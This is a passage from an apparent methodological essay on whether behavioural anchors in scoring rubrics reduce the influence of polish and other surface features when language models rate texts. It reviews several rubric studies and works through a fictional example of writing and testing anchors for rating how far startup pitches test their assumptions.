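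There is better evidence that supervisors rely on job knowledge as a proxy for performance. The National Research Council describes John Hunter's (1983) analysis of 14 studies, which compared supervisors' ratings with tests of job knowledge and samples of actual work. Job knowledge was about twice as important as job performance in determining the ratings. Guion, another psychologist, suggested that this may be because supervisors mostly deal with employees by talking to them, and conversation reveals what people know more readily than how well they work.

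This reliance on knowledge resembles judging an idea by how well the founder writes about it. But knowledge contributes to good work, and the work samples measured what employees could do under observation, not what they did every day, so this isn't a clear case of substituting knowledge for performance. Hunter's analysis didn't compare scales with and without anchors, so we can't tell from it whether anchors would have reduced the reliance on knowledge.

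Camuffo and colleagues cite Krippendorff's textbook on content analysis to support the claim that people who code texts without anchors fall back on surface proxies. Methodological advice from a textbook is a reason to take this causal claim seriously, but it isn't a test of it. Testing it would require people to score polished and plain versions of the same ideas, with and without anchors, and none of the studies of human raters described here did this.

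The history of anchored scales therefore gives some evidence that careful scale development helps, particularly defining the dimensions clearly and training raters to apply them. It doesn't show that anchors solved the problem for human raters. A researcher who adds a few examples to a vague rubric has done only the part of Smith and Kendall's method with the weakest evidence of benefit.

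## Do anchors help language models?

Camuffo and colleagues' third claim is that behavioural anchors can stop language models from scoring surface proxies. They argue by analogy with human raters, and the argument needs four premises:

1. When a scale's levels are undefined, human raters fall back on general impressions.
2. Behavioural anchors reduce this tendency in people.
3. Language models score surface features for a similar reason, namely that the instructions don't say what each level means.
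4. Anchors in the prompt remove that reason.

The research on human raters only weakly supports the first two premises, since printed examples added little to scales that already had clear dimensions. But anchors could help models either more or less than they helped supervisors if models go wrong for different reasons than people do.

### How a model differs from a supervisor

Some of the problems with using anchors in workplaces don't exist for models. Supervisors remembered incidents poorly and had reasons to inflate their ratings, whereas a model has the whole pitch in its prompt and won't have to discuss the rating with the founder.

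Models have other problems that an anchor may not fix. An anchor supplies missing information, for example that a pitch needs paying customers to earn a 4. This should help a model that scored polish only because the prompt specified nothing better to score. But some models have learned to associate polish with quality, and an anchor doesn't remove that association, which could still affect the score whenever a pitch falls between two anchors. Label priors are a similar obstacle, since fuller prompts corrected only about a third of the models' errors in Casanova and colleagues' study of toxicity.

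Models also lack the rater training that often accompanies anchored scales. Scored examples in the prompt are the nearest equivalent, but they give a model no feedback on its mistakes. Fine-tuning provides that feedback, but a fine-tuned model may score without using the anchors, much as it can label without using a codebook's definitions.

The third premise is therefore partly right at best. Undefined levels are one cause of bad scores, and experiments are needed to measure how much defining them improves the scores.

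### Three ways to improve

Suppose an expert gives three pitches a 2, a 3 and a 4, and a model gives them a 3, a 4 and a 5. The model ranks the pitches correctly, but a fund that invites every founder with at least a 4 would invite two founders instead of one. An anchor that states what a 4 requires could correct the scores without changing the ranking.

Better agreement with human raters is a separate result, and it depends on the statistic. In this example, the model's generous scoring lowers quadratic weighted kappa but does not affect a rank correlation.

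Neither result shows that the model depends less on surface features. Showing this would require the score to change less than before when someone rewrites the same pitch in better prose. Agreement can rise while this dependence gets worse if the better-written pitches in the sample also tend to have better ideas.

### Essay scores with and without a rubric

The simplest test is to keep the texts fixed and vary the rubric. Yoshida (2025), in *Do We Need a Detailed Rubric for Automated Essay Scoring*, did this with 12,100 essays from an English test for foreign learners. Experts had rated each essay as low, medium or high. Four models scored the essays from 0 to 5 under three conditions:

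- the test's own rubric, which has 375 words;
- a simplified rubric of 78 words, with one line for each score;
- no rubric, only an instruction to use a scale from 0 to 5.

Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3 70B agreed with the experts more when given either rubric than when given none. Compared with the simplified rubric, the full one raised quadratic weighted kappa by less than 0.01 for Claude and Llama and made no significant difference for GPT-4o-mini. Gemini 1.5 Flash did best with no rubric and worst with the full one.

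Part of the benefit may come from models using the scale better. To compare the scores with the experts' ratings, Yoshida counted scores above 3 as high, 3 as medium and below 3 as low. Without a rubric, the prompt didn't indicate that a medium essay should get a 3. More detailed rubrics made this problem worse for Gemini, whose scores rose with rubric length and moved further from the experts' ratings. Yoshida suggests that Gemini may have handled long prompts poorly, as some small models did with longer codebooks. However, its longest prompts averaged only about 1,000 tokens.

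The experiment compares defined levels with undefined ones, but it does not test behavioural anchors. The simplified rubric describes a 4 only in general terms, as an essay that "addresses the topic well, with good organization and examples". The essays also test language ability, so grammar and vocabulary are part of the construct, and a model that responded strongly to polished English would often be right to do so.

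All four models were small or old by current standards, and their kappas were around 0.6. Yoshida cites 0.8 to 0.9 as typical for two experts.

### Adding scored examples

*Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement* (Huynh, Shelby and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of adding scored examples to an existing rubric. GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-70B scored student essays from three writing tasks on criteria such as ideas, word choice and content. In one condition, the model got the rubric for one criterion at a time. In another, it also got more context and three example essays, scored high, medium and low.

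Huynh and colleagues measured agreement with the human scores using Kendall's tau, a rank correlation where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. The table shows five of the 13 combinations of task and criterion.

| Task and criterion | GPT-4o, rubric only | GPT-4o, with examples | Llama, rubric only | Llama, with examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task 1, ideas | 0.474 | 0.552 | 0.552 | 0.552 |
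| Task 1, word choice | 0.452 | 0.554 | 0.547 | 0.507 |
| Task 1, sentence fluency | 0.459 | 0.553 | 0.559 | 0.523 |
| Task 4, content | 0.673 | 0.698 | 0.698 | 0.701 |
| Task 6, content | 0.610 | 0.676 | 0.680 | 0.694 |

GPT-4o's agreement rose significantly on all 13. Llama's rose on two, fell on three and did not change significantly on the other eight. With the examples, GPT-4o reached roughly the level Llama had reached without them. One possible explanation is that noise in the human scores keeps either model's agreement from rising much higher, in which case examples can only help a model that starts below that limit.

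Llama benefited more when Huynh and colleagues asked about each criterion in a separate request instead of all at once. Its tau for language on task 4 rose from 0.573 to 0.630, and most other criteria improved too. They suspect that a model that has scored one criterion tends to give the next a similar score, much like the halo effect in supervisors' ratings.

The choice of examples might encourage the same error. The high-scoring essay had top scores on every criterion, and the other two also had uniform scores. A model could learn from them that good ideas and good word choice always go together. If the human raters made the same assumption, the model's agreement with them would rise despite the error.

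When a prompt includes scored examples, the explanation of each score may matter more than the score itself. When GPT-4o gave essays a single overall grade, its original instructions contained 10 to 18 scored essays. Cutting them to three lowered its tau from 0.437 to 0.387 on task 1, where each example came with reasons for its score. On task 6, where the examples had no explanations, the same cut raised tau slightly, from 0.629 to 0.644. This fits the evidence that human raters learn from hearing why a performance got its score. But the tasks also had different kinds of rubric, so Huynh and colleagues can't be sure that the explanations made the difference.

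Outside essays, the benefit was less certain. The two models also scored how well chatbots had followed 50 instructions. Adding three scored examples raised tau for the overall score from 0.536 to 0.585 for GPT-4o and from 0.470 to 0.578 for Llama, but neither change was statistically significant. The examples made little difference on specific yes-or-no questions about the replies. They came from other instructions and used other questions, so the model could learn little from them about the case it had to judge.

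All of these results concern how models rank the texts. Huynh and colleagues chose a rank correlation because models often use a narrower range of scores than people do, and they did not want to count this as disagreement. That was sensible for their purpose, but it means the study can't show whether examples help models use the scale better.

### When a number has the wrong everyday meaning

More recent models may need less help with familiar concepts. Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, had ten models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, rate about 500 sentences for sentiment and another 500 or so for toxicity. They compared the models' ratings of each sentence with the average rating from 10 to 15 people. The shortest of three prompts contained little more than the task and the scale. The medium prompt added fuller instructions and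 three examples. The longest described each point on the scale and added scoring principles, a step-by-step procedure and more examples.

For sentiment, Krippendorff's alpha was about 0.96 with all three prompts, which left almost no room for improvement. For toxicity, alpha rose from 0.910 with the shortest prompt to 0.916 with the medium one and 0.941 with the longest.

Most of the gain for toxicity came from one of the four scales Vaugrante and Hagendorff used, which ran from −3 to 3. On that scale, the models rated sentences as too toxic by an average of 0.31 points after conversion to a seven-point scale, probably because a model can reasonably take 0 to mean "not toxic", when a harmless sentence should get −3. The longest prompt reduced the error by stating what the numbers meant.

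This is good evidence that written descriptions can correct a model's use of a scale when the numbers have a misleading everyday meaning. But the longest prompt changed several other things too, so the level descriptions may not have caused the improvement on their own. The sentences were also fairly easy to rate, since another model had written them to have different degrees of toxicity or sentiment, and the human raters probably used the ordinary meanings of both words. A definition adds little when the researcher's construct matches the label prior, but such a match is unlikely for idea quality.

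A second task suggests that a more detailed prompt can make models stricter without making them more accurate. The ten models judged whether 600 answers to difficult exam questions were right, with the correct answer in the prompt. Average accuracy was 96.5% and hardly depended on the prompt. However, 81% of the errors with the shortest prompt were wrong answers accepted as right, compared with 52% with the longest. The longest prompt would therefore give a better estimate of the share of correct answers, because errors in opposite directions nearly cancel out. The figures are somewhat uncertain because Vaugrante and Hagendorff took most of the reference verdicts from a consensus of the models themselves.

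### Nine described levels and no common standard

A model may not use a scale as people do, even when every level is described. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (Lyu and Thompson, 2026) compared models with American workers who had rated AI-written responses to tasks from their own occupations. The workers said how a manager would view each response, on a scale from 1 to 9. A 1 means that the response needs complete rework, a 6 that it needs minor edits, and a 7 that it is minimally sufficient without edits. Responses rated 7 or higher count as acceptable.

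Lyu and Thompson tested 33 combinations of model and prompt on 4,501 ratings, using the same nine descriptions. For pairs of responses to the same task, every combination did better than chance at picking the one the worker had rated higher. The median accuracy was 63% and the best was 66%, counting ties as half right.

The scores themselves were much further apart. Workers rated 61.1% of the responses as acceptable. Claude Opus 4.7 rated 3.0% as acceptable, while Llama-3.3-70B gave almost everything an 8 and accepted 97.9%. GPT-OSS-120B came within 0.12 points of the workers' average score but accepted 78.4% of responses, because many of its scores fell just above the threshold. The combinations that ranked responses best did not reliably give scores closest to the workers'.

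Not all of these disagreements are errors by the models. Each response had only one worker's rating, and workers may be more lenient than the managers whose view they were asked to imagine. But the models also disagreed widely with one another, so the descriptions did not give them a common standard.

The wording of the scale may explain part of this. "Requires minor edits" leaves the rater to decide which faults are minor, and those differ between a legal summary and a lesson plan. A behavioural anchor could require a legal summary to name the right court and state the ruling correctly, but that would be useless for rating a lesson plan. A single scale for hundreds of occupations has to use general descriptions, so the audit is stronger evidence about those than about behavioural anchors.

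Every version of the audit included the nine descriptions, so it can't show whether they helped. It did test the effect of adding a worked example to the prompt for one model, Qwen3.5-9B. The example was another task from the same field, with several responses and the rating each had received.

| Prompt | Pairs ordered correctly | Average score minus workers' | Rated acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|
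| One response at a time, no worked example | 55.8% | −1.09 | 47.6% |
| One response at a time, with worked example | 59.4% | −2.01 | 31.5% |
| All responses together, no worked example | 62.7% | −1.61 | 38.1% |
| All responses together, with worked example | 63.4% | −1.58 | 36.0% |

When Qwen rated responses one at a time, the worked example improved its ordering of them but made its scores much too harsh. When Qwen saw all the responses to a task together, the example changed little. Adding a rubric to the prompt with the example and all the responses raised the share of responses rated acceptable to 52.9%, closer to the workers' figure, but slightly lowered the share of correctly ordered pairs, to 61.5%. These results come from one small model, and the drop in correctly ordered pairs could be noise. Still, a researcher who chose among these prompts by how well they ordered the responses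 would have rejected the one with the most accurate acceptance rate.

Lyu and Thompson also fitted a simple statistical model to about 36,600 other worker ratings, using only how often each word appeared in a response. The model had no access to the task, yet it ordered 64.3% of pairs correctly, almost as many as the best language model. A method can therefore reach this level of agreement without checking whether a response did the job, so the agreement doesn't rule out that the language models used a surface proxy. It also doesn't show that they relied on vocabulary, because the statistical model had far more ratings to learn from and may have used word frequencies to identify which AI system wrote each response.

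### Anchors that a model wrote for itself

Surgeons' remarks to trainees during operations are short and concrete, so they suit behavioural anchors well. In *A Multi-Instance LLM Framework for Rating the Quality of Surgical Feedback*, Kocielnik, Knudsen and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o rate 4,210 such remarks on six behaviourally anchored scales: encouragement, urgency, actionability, timeliness, clarity and reflection.

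GPT-4o had also created the scales. In five sessions, it read 50 remarks and proposed criteria for judging them. Kocielnik and colleagues grouped the criteria that produced similar scores, and GPT-4o wrote one definition for each group. The finished scales describe scores of 1, 3 and 5 and give examples of each. For actionability, "Be more careful" is a 1, "Adjust your grip" is a 3, and "Move your needle holder 2 cm forward" is a 5.

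The method lacks the retranslation step that Smith and Kendall used to find unclear anchors, but people had some influence on the rubric. Two raters with surgical knowledge first scored 30 practice remarks. If the raters agreed with each other but not with GPT-4o, the researchers could add the remark to the rubric as an example.

On 30 further remarks, GPT-4o's agreement with the average of the two raters ranged from 0.54 to 0.79 (weighted kappa), depending on the scale. The two raters' agreement with each other ranged from 0.44 to 0.79. These figures are imprecise because the sample is small. The raters had also discussed the practice remarks, which probably improved their agreement too.

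Timeliness was the weakest scale for both the raters and GPT-4o because it depends on when a remark was made, and they saw only a transcript of the remark without any times. A remark gets a 1 if it comes long after the trainee's action and a 5 if it comes during the action. The raters and the model had to infer the timing from the wording, as with "You're coag'ing again!", which the rubric lists as a 5. This is an example of what Aich and colleagues call Ungrounded Verification. GPT-4o wrote this scale even though its instructions asked for criteria that a rater could apply without timing information.

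Kocielnik and colleagues argue that anchors limit the influence of a model's own notion of a construct, and that the model's agreement with human raters confirms this. But nobody scored the same remarks without the anchors, so GPT-4o might have agreed with the raters just as well with only the six names and definitions.

Other results from the study weaken the argument. Two more models, Mistral Small 3.2 and Qwen3-Next, scored all the remarks with the finished rubric. If the anchors had overridden each model's own notion of the constructs, the models should have agreed closely, but their average kappas with GPT-4o were only 0.53 and 0.60, respectively. For encouragement, which has anchors as plain as "Excellent work!", Mistral's kappa was 0.25. About 90% of the scores were within one point of GPT-4o's, so the disagreements were mostly small. Kocielnik and colleagues suggest that the models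 may still define the constructs differently.

The scores helped to predict whether a trainee changed what they were doing after a remark, as other annotators had separately recorded. Given one remark that led to a change and one that did not, the prediction ranked the first higher about 75% of the time. This supports the six criteria as a way of describing feedback, though scores without anchors might have predicted the trainees' behaviour equally well.

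### Criteria written by people and by models

Writing good criteria takes time. *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) measured how much is lost when a model writes them instead. It contains 1,147 pairs of chatbot replies for which people had already chosen the better reply. In many of the pairs, surface features favour the worse reply, which is at least one and a half times as long, has better formatting, or sounds more confident and professional.

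For each instruction, experts wrote a checklist of two to ten yes-or-no criteria without seeing the replies. The criteria for a walking tour for elderly people, for instance, would include rest breaks, even though the user did not ask for them. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026), a survey of rubrics for language models, distinguishes these "atomic" criteria, which check whether something is present, from "analytic" ones, which measure how much of it there is. Only analytic criteria have levels for an anchor to define, so RubricBench tests explicit criteria in general, not anchored scales.

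Each judge chose the better reply without a rubric, with a rubric it had written itself, and with the experts' rubric. The table shows the percentage of correct choices for five of the seven judges.

| Judge | No rubric | Own rubric | Experts' rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2 | 46.7 | 73.4 |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 38.8 | 57.8 | 84.9 |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5 | 54.6 | 82.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3 | 60.4 | 82.5 |
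| Qwen3.5-Plus | 56.9 | 59.3 | 84.2 |

Guessing would give 50%. For all seven judges, the experts' rubrics beat the judges' own by 22 to 28 percentage points. Without a rubric, every other judge except DeepSeek did better than GPT-4o-mini, but the gap between the two kinds of rubric remained.

The judges' own rubrics mostly failed because they contained the wrong criteria. Zhang and colleagues examined five methods that use models to write rubrics. The methods recovered 26% to 54% of the experts' criteria, and 54% to 76% of the criteria they produced matched none of the experts'. Zhang and colleagues call the unmatched criteria hallucinations, which is too harsh, since a criterion can be sensible even if the experts left it out. Gemini 3 Flash chose correctly 75% of the time with just two of the experts' criteria per instruction, compared with 58% with its own complete rubrics. Generating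 more rubrics and combining them did not help.

For example, one user asked for a program that converts every possible database query from one language to another. The experts' rubric required the reply to acknowledge that this is unrealistic and state which queries the program covers. The model's rubric did not address this problem and instead required a particular software library and design pattern. It favoured a reply that falsely claimed to handle every query over one that stated its limits.

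Zhang and colleagues describe this as a focus on surface form, but their evidence that model-written rubrics generally reward length and formatting is thin. It consists of individual cases, and a demand for a certain library is an implementation detail, not a matter of length or layout. A general tendency would be a serious problem, because the rubrics would then contain the proxies they were supposed to exclude. Zhang and colleagues' counts instead show that 18% of the model-written criteria were unnecessary for the instruction, compared with 10% of the experts'.

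### Do written criteria make models less sensitive to polish?

RubricBench comes closer than the other comparisons to measuring dependence on surface features, because a judge that prefers long, well-formatted replies will do badly on it. Without a rubric, GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek chose correctly less than half the time, as one would expect from such a judge. The experts' rubrics raised both models' scores well above chance.

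But two things complicate this reading. The overall scores combine the misleading pairs with others that Zhang and colleagues selected because the instructions were complex or because judge models had reasoned badly about them. The low scores without a rubric are therefore partly a result of this selection. The experts' rubrics also added information that was missing from the judges' reasoning. If a rubric states that an honest reply should admit the task is impossible, a judge can choose correctly even if its bias towards long replies is unchanged. Separating the effect of this information from any reduction in bias would require the same judges to compare replies that differ only in form, with and without the rubric.

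A correct rubric did not always determine the final choice either. In one case, a judge wrote that a reply failed an essential requirement by not providing complete replacement code, but chose that reply because it explained the problem better. In another, both replies met every criterion, and the judge broke the tie using a consideration outside the rubric. These are single cases, but they show that a preference outside the rubric can decide the outcome. This counts against the fourth premise, at least in its strong form.

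None of these studies varied the level descriptions and measured the effect of polish in the same experiment. Neither did Walsh and Ivan, who had no vaguer prompt to compare with theirs, or Li and colleagues, whose stricter prompt did not describe the levels. Whether behavioural anchors reduce the effect of polish is still unknown.

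## Writing and testing anchors for a language model

No published study settles whether anchors reduce the effect of polish, so researchers have to test their anchors on the construct, model and texts they are using. Suppose a researcher wants to use founders' pitches to rate how far they test their assumptions. Camuffo and colleagues mention similar research in which a language model scores how "scientific" founders' decision-making is. Assumption testing is easier to anchor than idea quality, because a pitch can describe a test, whereas experts often disagree about which ideas are good. The pitches and results in this example are fictional.

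### Defining the construct

The researcher first defines assumption testing as the extent to which a pitch reports that the founders checked a belief their business depends on, in a way that could have shown it to be wrong, and acted on the result.

The word "reports" matters because the model is given only what the founders wrote. Founders who ran careful tests but didn't mention them will get a low score, and founders who made up a test may get a high one. To find out what founders actually did, the researcher would need interviews or company records.

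The definition also needs boundaries with similar properties:

- Confidence doesn't count. A founder who is certain of success but has tested nothing gets a 1.
- Writing quality doesn't count, as long as the rater can tell what the founders did.
- A test that went badly counts as much as one that went well.
- Sales figures count only if the founders used them to check a belief.

If a pitch describes several tests, the rater scores the most complete one. Without this rule, one rater might score the best test and another the average.

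### A first draft of the anchors

Each anchor combines a rule with an example that shows what the rule means in practice. The rule covers cases that the example doesn't.

| Score | Rule | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The founders state a belief and report no attempt to check it | "Restaurant owners hate counting stock and will pay to avoid it." |
| 2 | They mention opinions, research or a pilot but describe no test of the belief itself | "We showed the app to a few owners, and they loved it." |
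| 3 | They ran a test that could have shown the belief to be wrong | "We offered 40 restaurants a paid trial, and nine signed up." |
| 4 | Before the test, they also set a threshold for success | "We had agreed to give up on restaurants if fewer than ten of 40 paid. Twelve did." |
| 5 | The result also changed a decision | "We had agreed to give up on restaurants if fewer than ten of 40 paid. Nine did, so we now sell to hotels." |

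The threshold has to come first because founders who choose it afterwards can call almost any result a success.

Under the rule for a 5, founders whose belief was right could never get the top score, because they have no reason to change their plans. The researcher can fix this by adding that going ahead also counts if the founders had put a specific step, such as hiring, on hold until they had the result.

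### Counter-examples

The examples in the table are all short and plainly written, so they don't show the model what to do when style and content conflict. Complete pitches can do this. The following one gets a 1:

> Restaurants lose a fortune to spoiled food, and owners are desperate for a better way. Our groundbreaking platform replaces guesswork with precision. With a world-class team and a market worth billions, we are ready to transform how kitchens buy.

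This one gets a 5:

> we was thinking restaurants will pay for app that count the stock. before we start we say, if less then 10 from 40 pay for trial, is no good. only 9 payed. so we stop with restaurants and now we do hotels

The rubric should give the reason for each score. The polished pitch states beliefs about owners and the market but doesn't report testing them, while the clumsy one states the belief, the test, the threshold and the decision that followed.

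These two pitches alone could teach the model that bad grammar is a sign of testing. The researcher should add a polished pitch that gets a 5 and a clumsy one that gets a 1, so that style doesn't predict the score in the examples.

### Retranslation with people and models

The researcher can adapt Smith and Kendall's retranslation to check whether others give each example its intended score.

Suppose the researcher has written 30 short examples. The researcher gives the five rules and the examples in random order, without the scores, to ten people who know about startups but did not help write the rubric. Three models from different developers do the same task, with each example in a separate request. An example passes if at least eight people and all three models choose the intended score.

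| Example | Intended score | People's choices | Models' choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| "We showed the app to a few owners, and they loved it." | 2 | Nine chose 2, one chose 3 | All chose 2 |
| "Only nine of 40 restaurants paid for a trial, so we switched to hotels." | 3 | Five chose 3, five chose 5 | One chose 3, two chose 5 |
| "We ran a rigorous, hypothesis-driven pilot." | 2 | Eight chose 2, two chose 3 | All chose 4 |

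The example about switching to hotels exposes a gap in the rules, which don't cover a test that changed a decision but had no threshold. The researcher could change the rule for a 4 to require either a threshold or a changed decision, and keep 5 for pitches with both, so that the example gets a 4. Rewording the example instead would only hide the gap. New people should check the revised rules, because the first group might remember the old ones.

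Most people applied the rule to the "hypothesis-driven pilot" as intended, but the models seem to have reacted to its scientific vocabulary. The example is worth keeping as another counter-example, with an explanation of why it gets only a 2.

Retranslation can't show whether the rules require the right things. For that, the researcher can ask experts whether each requirement is essential. Aich and colleagues use Lawshe's content validity ratio for this purpose:

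CVR = (n − N/2) / (N/2)

Here N is the number of experts, and n is the number who call the requirement essential. The ratio is 0.8 if nine out of ten experts call the threshold essential, and −0.4 if only three do.

In experiments with five experts simulated by GPT-5.5, Aich and colleagues found that rewriting criteria to reward superficial features lowered the average ratio most. Deleting criteria hardly changed it, because the experts rated only the criteria that remained. The researcher therefore also has to check for missing criteria.

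### Measuring the effect of polish

To test the finished rubric, the researcher takes 50 new business ideas and writes four versions of each pitch, one for every combination of polished or rough prose and strong or weak testing of the idea. The versions with strong testing should earn a 4, and those with weak testing should earn a 2. Pitches at the ends of the scale are less suitable, because a model that already gives a pitch a 5 can't raise the score for good prose.

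Someone other than the writer has to confirm that the polished and rough versions report the same facts. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) treats it as circular to assume that an edit changed what its author intended. A model asked to polish a pitch might turn "nine paid" into "strong demand from paying customers".

The researcher then scores all 200 pitches with three prompts. The first contains only the name "assumption testing" and the numbers 1 to 5. The second adds the definition and its boundaries, and the third also adds the anchors and counter-examples. The model, its settings and the answer format stay the same. The table shows fictional average scores.

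| Prompt | Strong test, polished | Strong test, rough | Weak test, polished | Weak test, rough | Effect of polish | Effect of testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name only | 4.5 | 3.5 | 3.7 | 2.5 | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| With definition | 4.3 | 3.7 | 2.9 | 2.3 | 0.6 | 1.4 |
| With definition and anchors | 4.2 | 3.9 | 2.4 | 2.1 | 0.3 | 1.8 |

The effect of polish is the average difference between polished and rough versions. With only the name, it is [(4.5 − 3.5) + (3.7 − 2.5)] / 2 = 1.1. The effect of testing is the average difference between strong and weak versions, or [(4.5 − 3.7) + (3.5 − 2.5)] / 2 = 0.9. Ideally, the effect of polish would be 0 and the effect of testing would be 2.

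In this example, the full rubric cuts the effect of polish by 0.8 points, but the definition alone accounts for 0.5 of that. A researcher who compared only the shortest and longest prompts would give the anchors too much credit. The remaining 0.3 needs a confidence interval, which the researcher can get by repeatedly resampling the 50 ideas while keeping the four versions of each together. If the interval includes zero, the test hasn't shown that anchors add anything to the definition.

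The two effects have to be read together. If both shrink, the model may just be giving more pitches a 3. If the effect of testing grows but polish still adds 1.1 points, the anchors have made the model's scores depend more on testing without removing its bias toward polish.

Human coders should score the same 200 pitches, without knowing what the experiment is about, to show whether polish sways them too.

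Running the prompt several times can't replace this experiment. *Reproducibility is not construct validity* (2026) scored submissions to a public consultation five times using a prompt with anchored scales. The intraclass correlations between runs were at least 0.994, but the paper stresses that this consistency does not make the scores valid.

### New names and new texts

The name "assumption testing" may itself affect the scores, for example if the model gives credit whenever a founder writes "test". To check, the researcher replaces the name with "property Q" throughout the prompt, including the examples, and scores the pitches again. If the scores change more than they do after an ordinary paraphrase, the model probably relies on the familiar name.

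The final check uses a random sample of real pitches that nobody looked at while writing the rubric. Human coders score the sample, and the researcher doesn't edit the prompt after seeing the results. If the results do lead to a revision, the researcher needs another sample to test it.

The sample should include industries that don't appear in the anchors, because an anchored prompt might work for restaurant software and fail for medical devices. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* describes an earlier study that found a similar problem. Researchers could predict the strength of evidence for clinical claims from the internal activity of every model they tested, but the signal depended largely on vocabulary and did not carry over to new topics.

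### How anchors fail

A model can match an anchor's wording instead of its meaning. It might give a 5 to "we set thresholds for everything and let data drive our decisions", which describes no test, and miss "we promised ourselves we'd quit unless ten of them paid", which describes a threshold without using the word. The researcher should include both kinds of sentence in the test set.

A prompt can introduce this mistake. Pita describes a study by Hou and colleagues that had GPT models code students' comments on a reading. One category was for comments in which students developed their own argument. A coder can recognise these only by comparing the comment with the reading, but the prompt told the model to look for words such as "think" and "believe". Giving the model the reading as well made it less accurate, which Pita takes as a sign that it was relying on surface features. The drop in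 accuracy could also be due to the longer prompt.

Anchors also fail when they cover too few kinds of cases. Every example in the restaurant scale involves customers who pay for a trial. A founder developing a drug can't sell trial doses, but can decide in advance to stop if a compound doesn't shrink tumours in mice. Under the rules, this plan could earn a 5, but a model that compares it with the examples might score it lower. Taking examples from several industries fixes this while keeping the rules general.

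Examples can shift the scores of all the other texts too. Pita cites research in which GPT labelled comments as expressing a moral concern for authority 96% more often than human coders, but 38% less often than the coders when the prompt included worked examples. To check for this, the researcher can write a second set of examples for the same five levels and score the pitches again. If the average score moves by half a point, the scores depend too much on the choice of examples.

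The model may not learn the intended rule from the examples. Pita also describes an experiment by Min and colleagues, who replaced the labels of the worked examples in prompts with random ones. Across twelve model configurations, performance fell by at most 5%. The tasks were simple and the models older, and Mishra and colleagues later found that relabelled examples had a large effect on Mistral. Shuffling the examples' scores is still a useful test. If the scores the model gives the pitches hardly change, it is not using the link between examples and levels.

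### The protocol for constructs and rubrics

Many of these steps are also in the protocol that Camuffo and colleagues recommend. Its part on constructs and rubrics asks researchers to do the following before they score the full set of texts:

1. Write down the construct, its boundaries and its dimensions, and then stop changing them.
2. Decide whether the model should return one label, several scores or a passage of text, and whether it should judge texts singly or compare them.
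3. Write a behavioural anchor for every point on the scale, based on observable cues, and add counter-examples.
4. Remove names and other identifying details that are not part of the construct.
5. Have experts review the anchors, for instance by sorting them into categories, and interview a few people about how they understand them.
6. Compare the model's scores with those of human coders on a small sample.

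For the comparison with human coders, they suggest a small multitrait-multimethod study, which measures several properties with several methods. In the startup example, the model and the human coders would each score both assumption testing and writing quality. The model's testing scores should correlate more strongly with the humans' testing scores than with its own writing scores. If the correlation were 0.4 with the humans' testing scores and 0.8 with its own writing scores, the model would probably be scoring something close to writing quality in both cases.

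The protocol also recommends "canary items", in which superficial cues conflict with the right answer. The polished pitch without a test would be one. The researcher should not use the same pitch as both a canary and an example in the prompt, since the model could then copy the right score from the example.

Camuffo and colleagues also recommend asking one question at a time. They had four models score a venture description from 0 to 100 on ten criteria, either one at a time or all together. For GPT-4o, this choice shifted the scores for the structure of the summary by about 15 points. The experiment doesn't show which scores were better, but it does show that a rubric validated one criterion at a time needs retesting if the researcher later combines the criteria.

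These recommendations are sensible, but the paper doesn't test its advice on anchors. Its main experiments vary the question, the model's role, the wording, the model and the answer format. None compares prompts with and without anchors.

The paper's appendix does include applications with anchored rubrics. In one application, two models scored 200 earnings-call transcripts for strategic clarity. For the goals criterion, a 5 required "measurable targets with deadlines" and a 1 meant "generic aspirations with no metrics". Weighted kappa between the two models ranged from 0.52 to 0.68, depending on the criterion. On 30 transcripts, their intraclass correlation with human consensus was 0.61. The models might have agreed equally well without the anchors.

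In another application, a model gave feedback on case analyses by 120 MBA students, some of whom felt that it rewarded length and polish over substance. The instructor added what the paper calls an explicit anchor, "Brevity with depth valued over verbosity". By the third assignment, agreement between the model and the instructor was 0.68.

The paper gives no earlier figure for comparison, and the instructor refined the rubric in other ways. The added line isn't a behavioural anchor, because it doesn't describe what an analysis at any level contains. It is closer to Li and colleagues' warning to their AI reviewers against rewarding presentation, which didn't make the reviewers less sensitive to tone. Camuffo and colleagues call their applications' settings realistic but don't identify the course or the companies, so the figures may be illustrative.

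### Splitting a construct into clauses

Even a well-tested anchored prompt returns only a number. The two-by-two experiment shows which changes to a text affect that number, but not why a particular pitch got a 4. Pita's method of grain calibration makes more of the labelling process visible by addressing three "opacities", or places where a researcher can't see how a text led to a label.

Definitional opacity arises when the model gets only the construct's name, so nobody knows which definition it is applying. Writing out the components that the theory requires fixes this. Inferential opacity remains if the model doesn't report which part of the text supports its judgement on each component, so it should quote a passage for each. Compositional opacity arises when nobody has stated how the judgements combine into a label, so the researcher has to supply an explicit rule. Pita argues that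 researchers must deal with these problems in this order, because a model can't quote evidence for components that nobody has specified.

He illustrates the method with care, his main example from moral foundations theory. The model answers three yes-or-no questions, which Pita calls clauses, and quotes the words that justify each answer:

- Does the text refer to suffering or vulnerability? This detects texts that might express care.
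- Is the welfare of a sentient being at stake, rather than just a negative feeling? This distinguishes care from neighbouring concepts such as disgust or conflict.
- Does the writer take an evaluative stance towards the suffering? This excludes neutral reports.

In the invented sentence "They left an old man shivering outside for hours, which is disgraceful", the model could quote "shivering" for the first question, "an old man shivering outside" for the second and "disgraceful" for the third. In "The patient reported severe pain in the left wrist", the answer to the last question is no, so the sentence doesn't express care, even though it mentions severe pain.

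The simplest rule would require three yeses. Pita instead suggests fitting a logistic regression, which gives each answer a weight according to how well it helps to predict human coders' labels:

P(care) = 1 / (1 + e^−(b₀ + b₁·detection + b₂·distinction + b₃·appraisal))

The researcher then compares the weights with the theory. If detection has a large weight and appraisal almost none, the rule is labelling texts as care because they mention suffering. The researcher rewrites the questions and refits the rule until the theory justifies every weight. "Grain" refers to how finely the questions divide the construct. Broad questions still hide complicated judgements, while very narrow ones ask about individual words.

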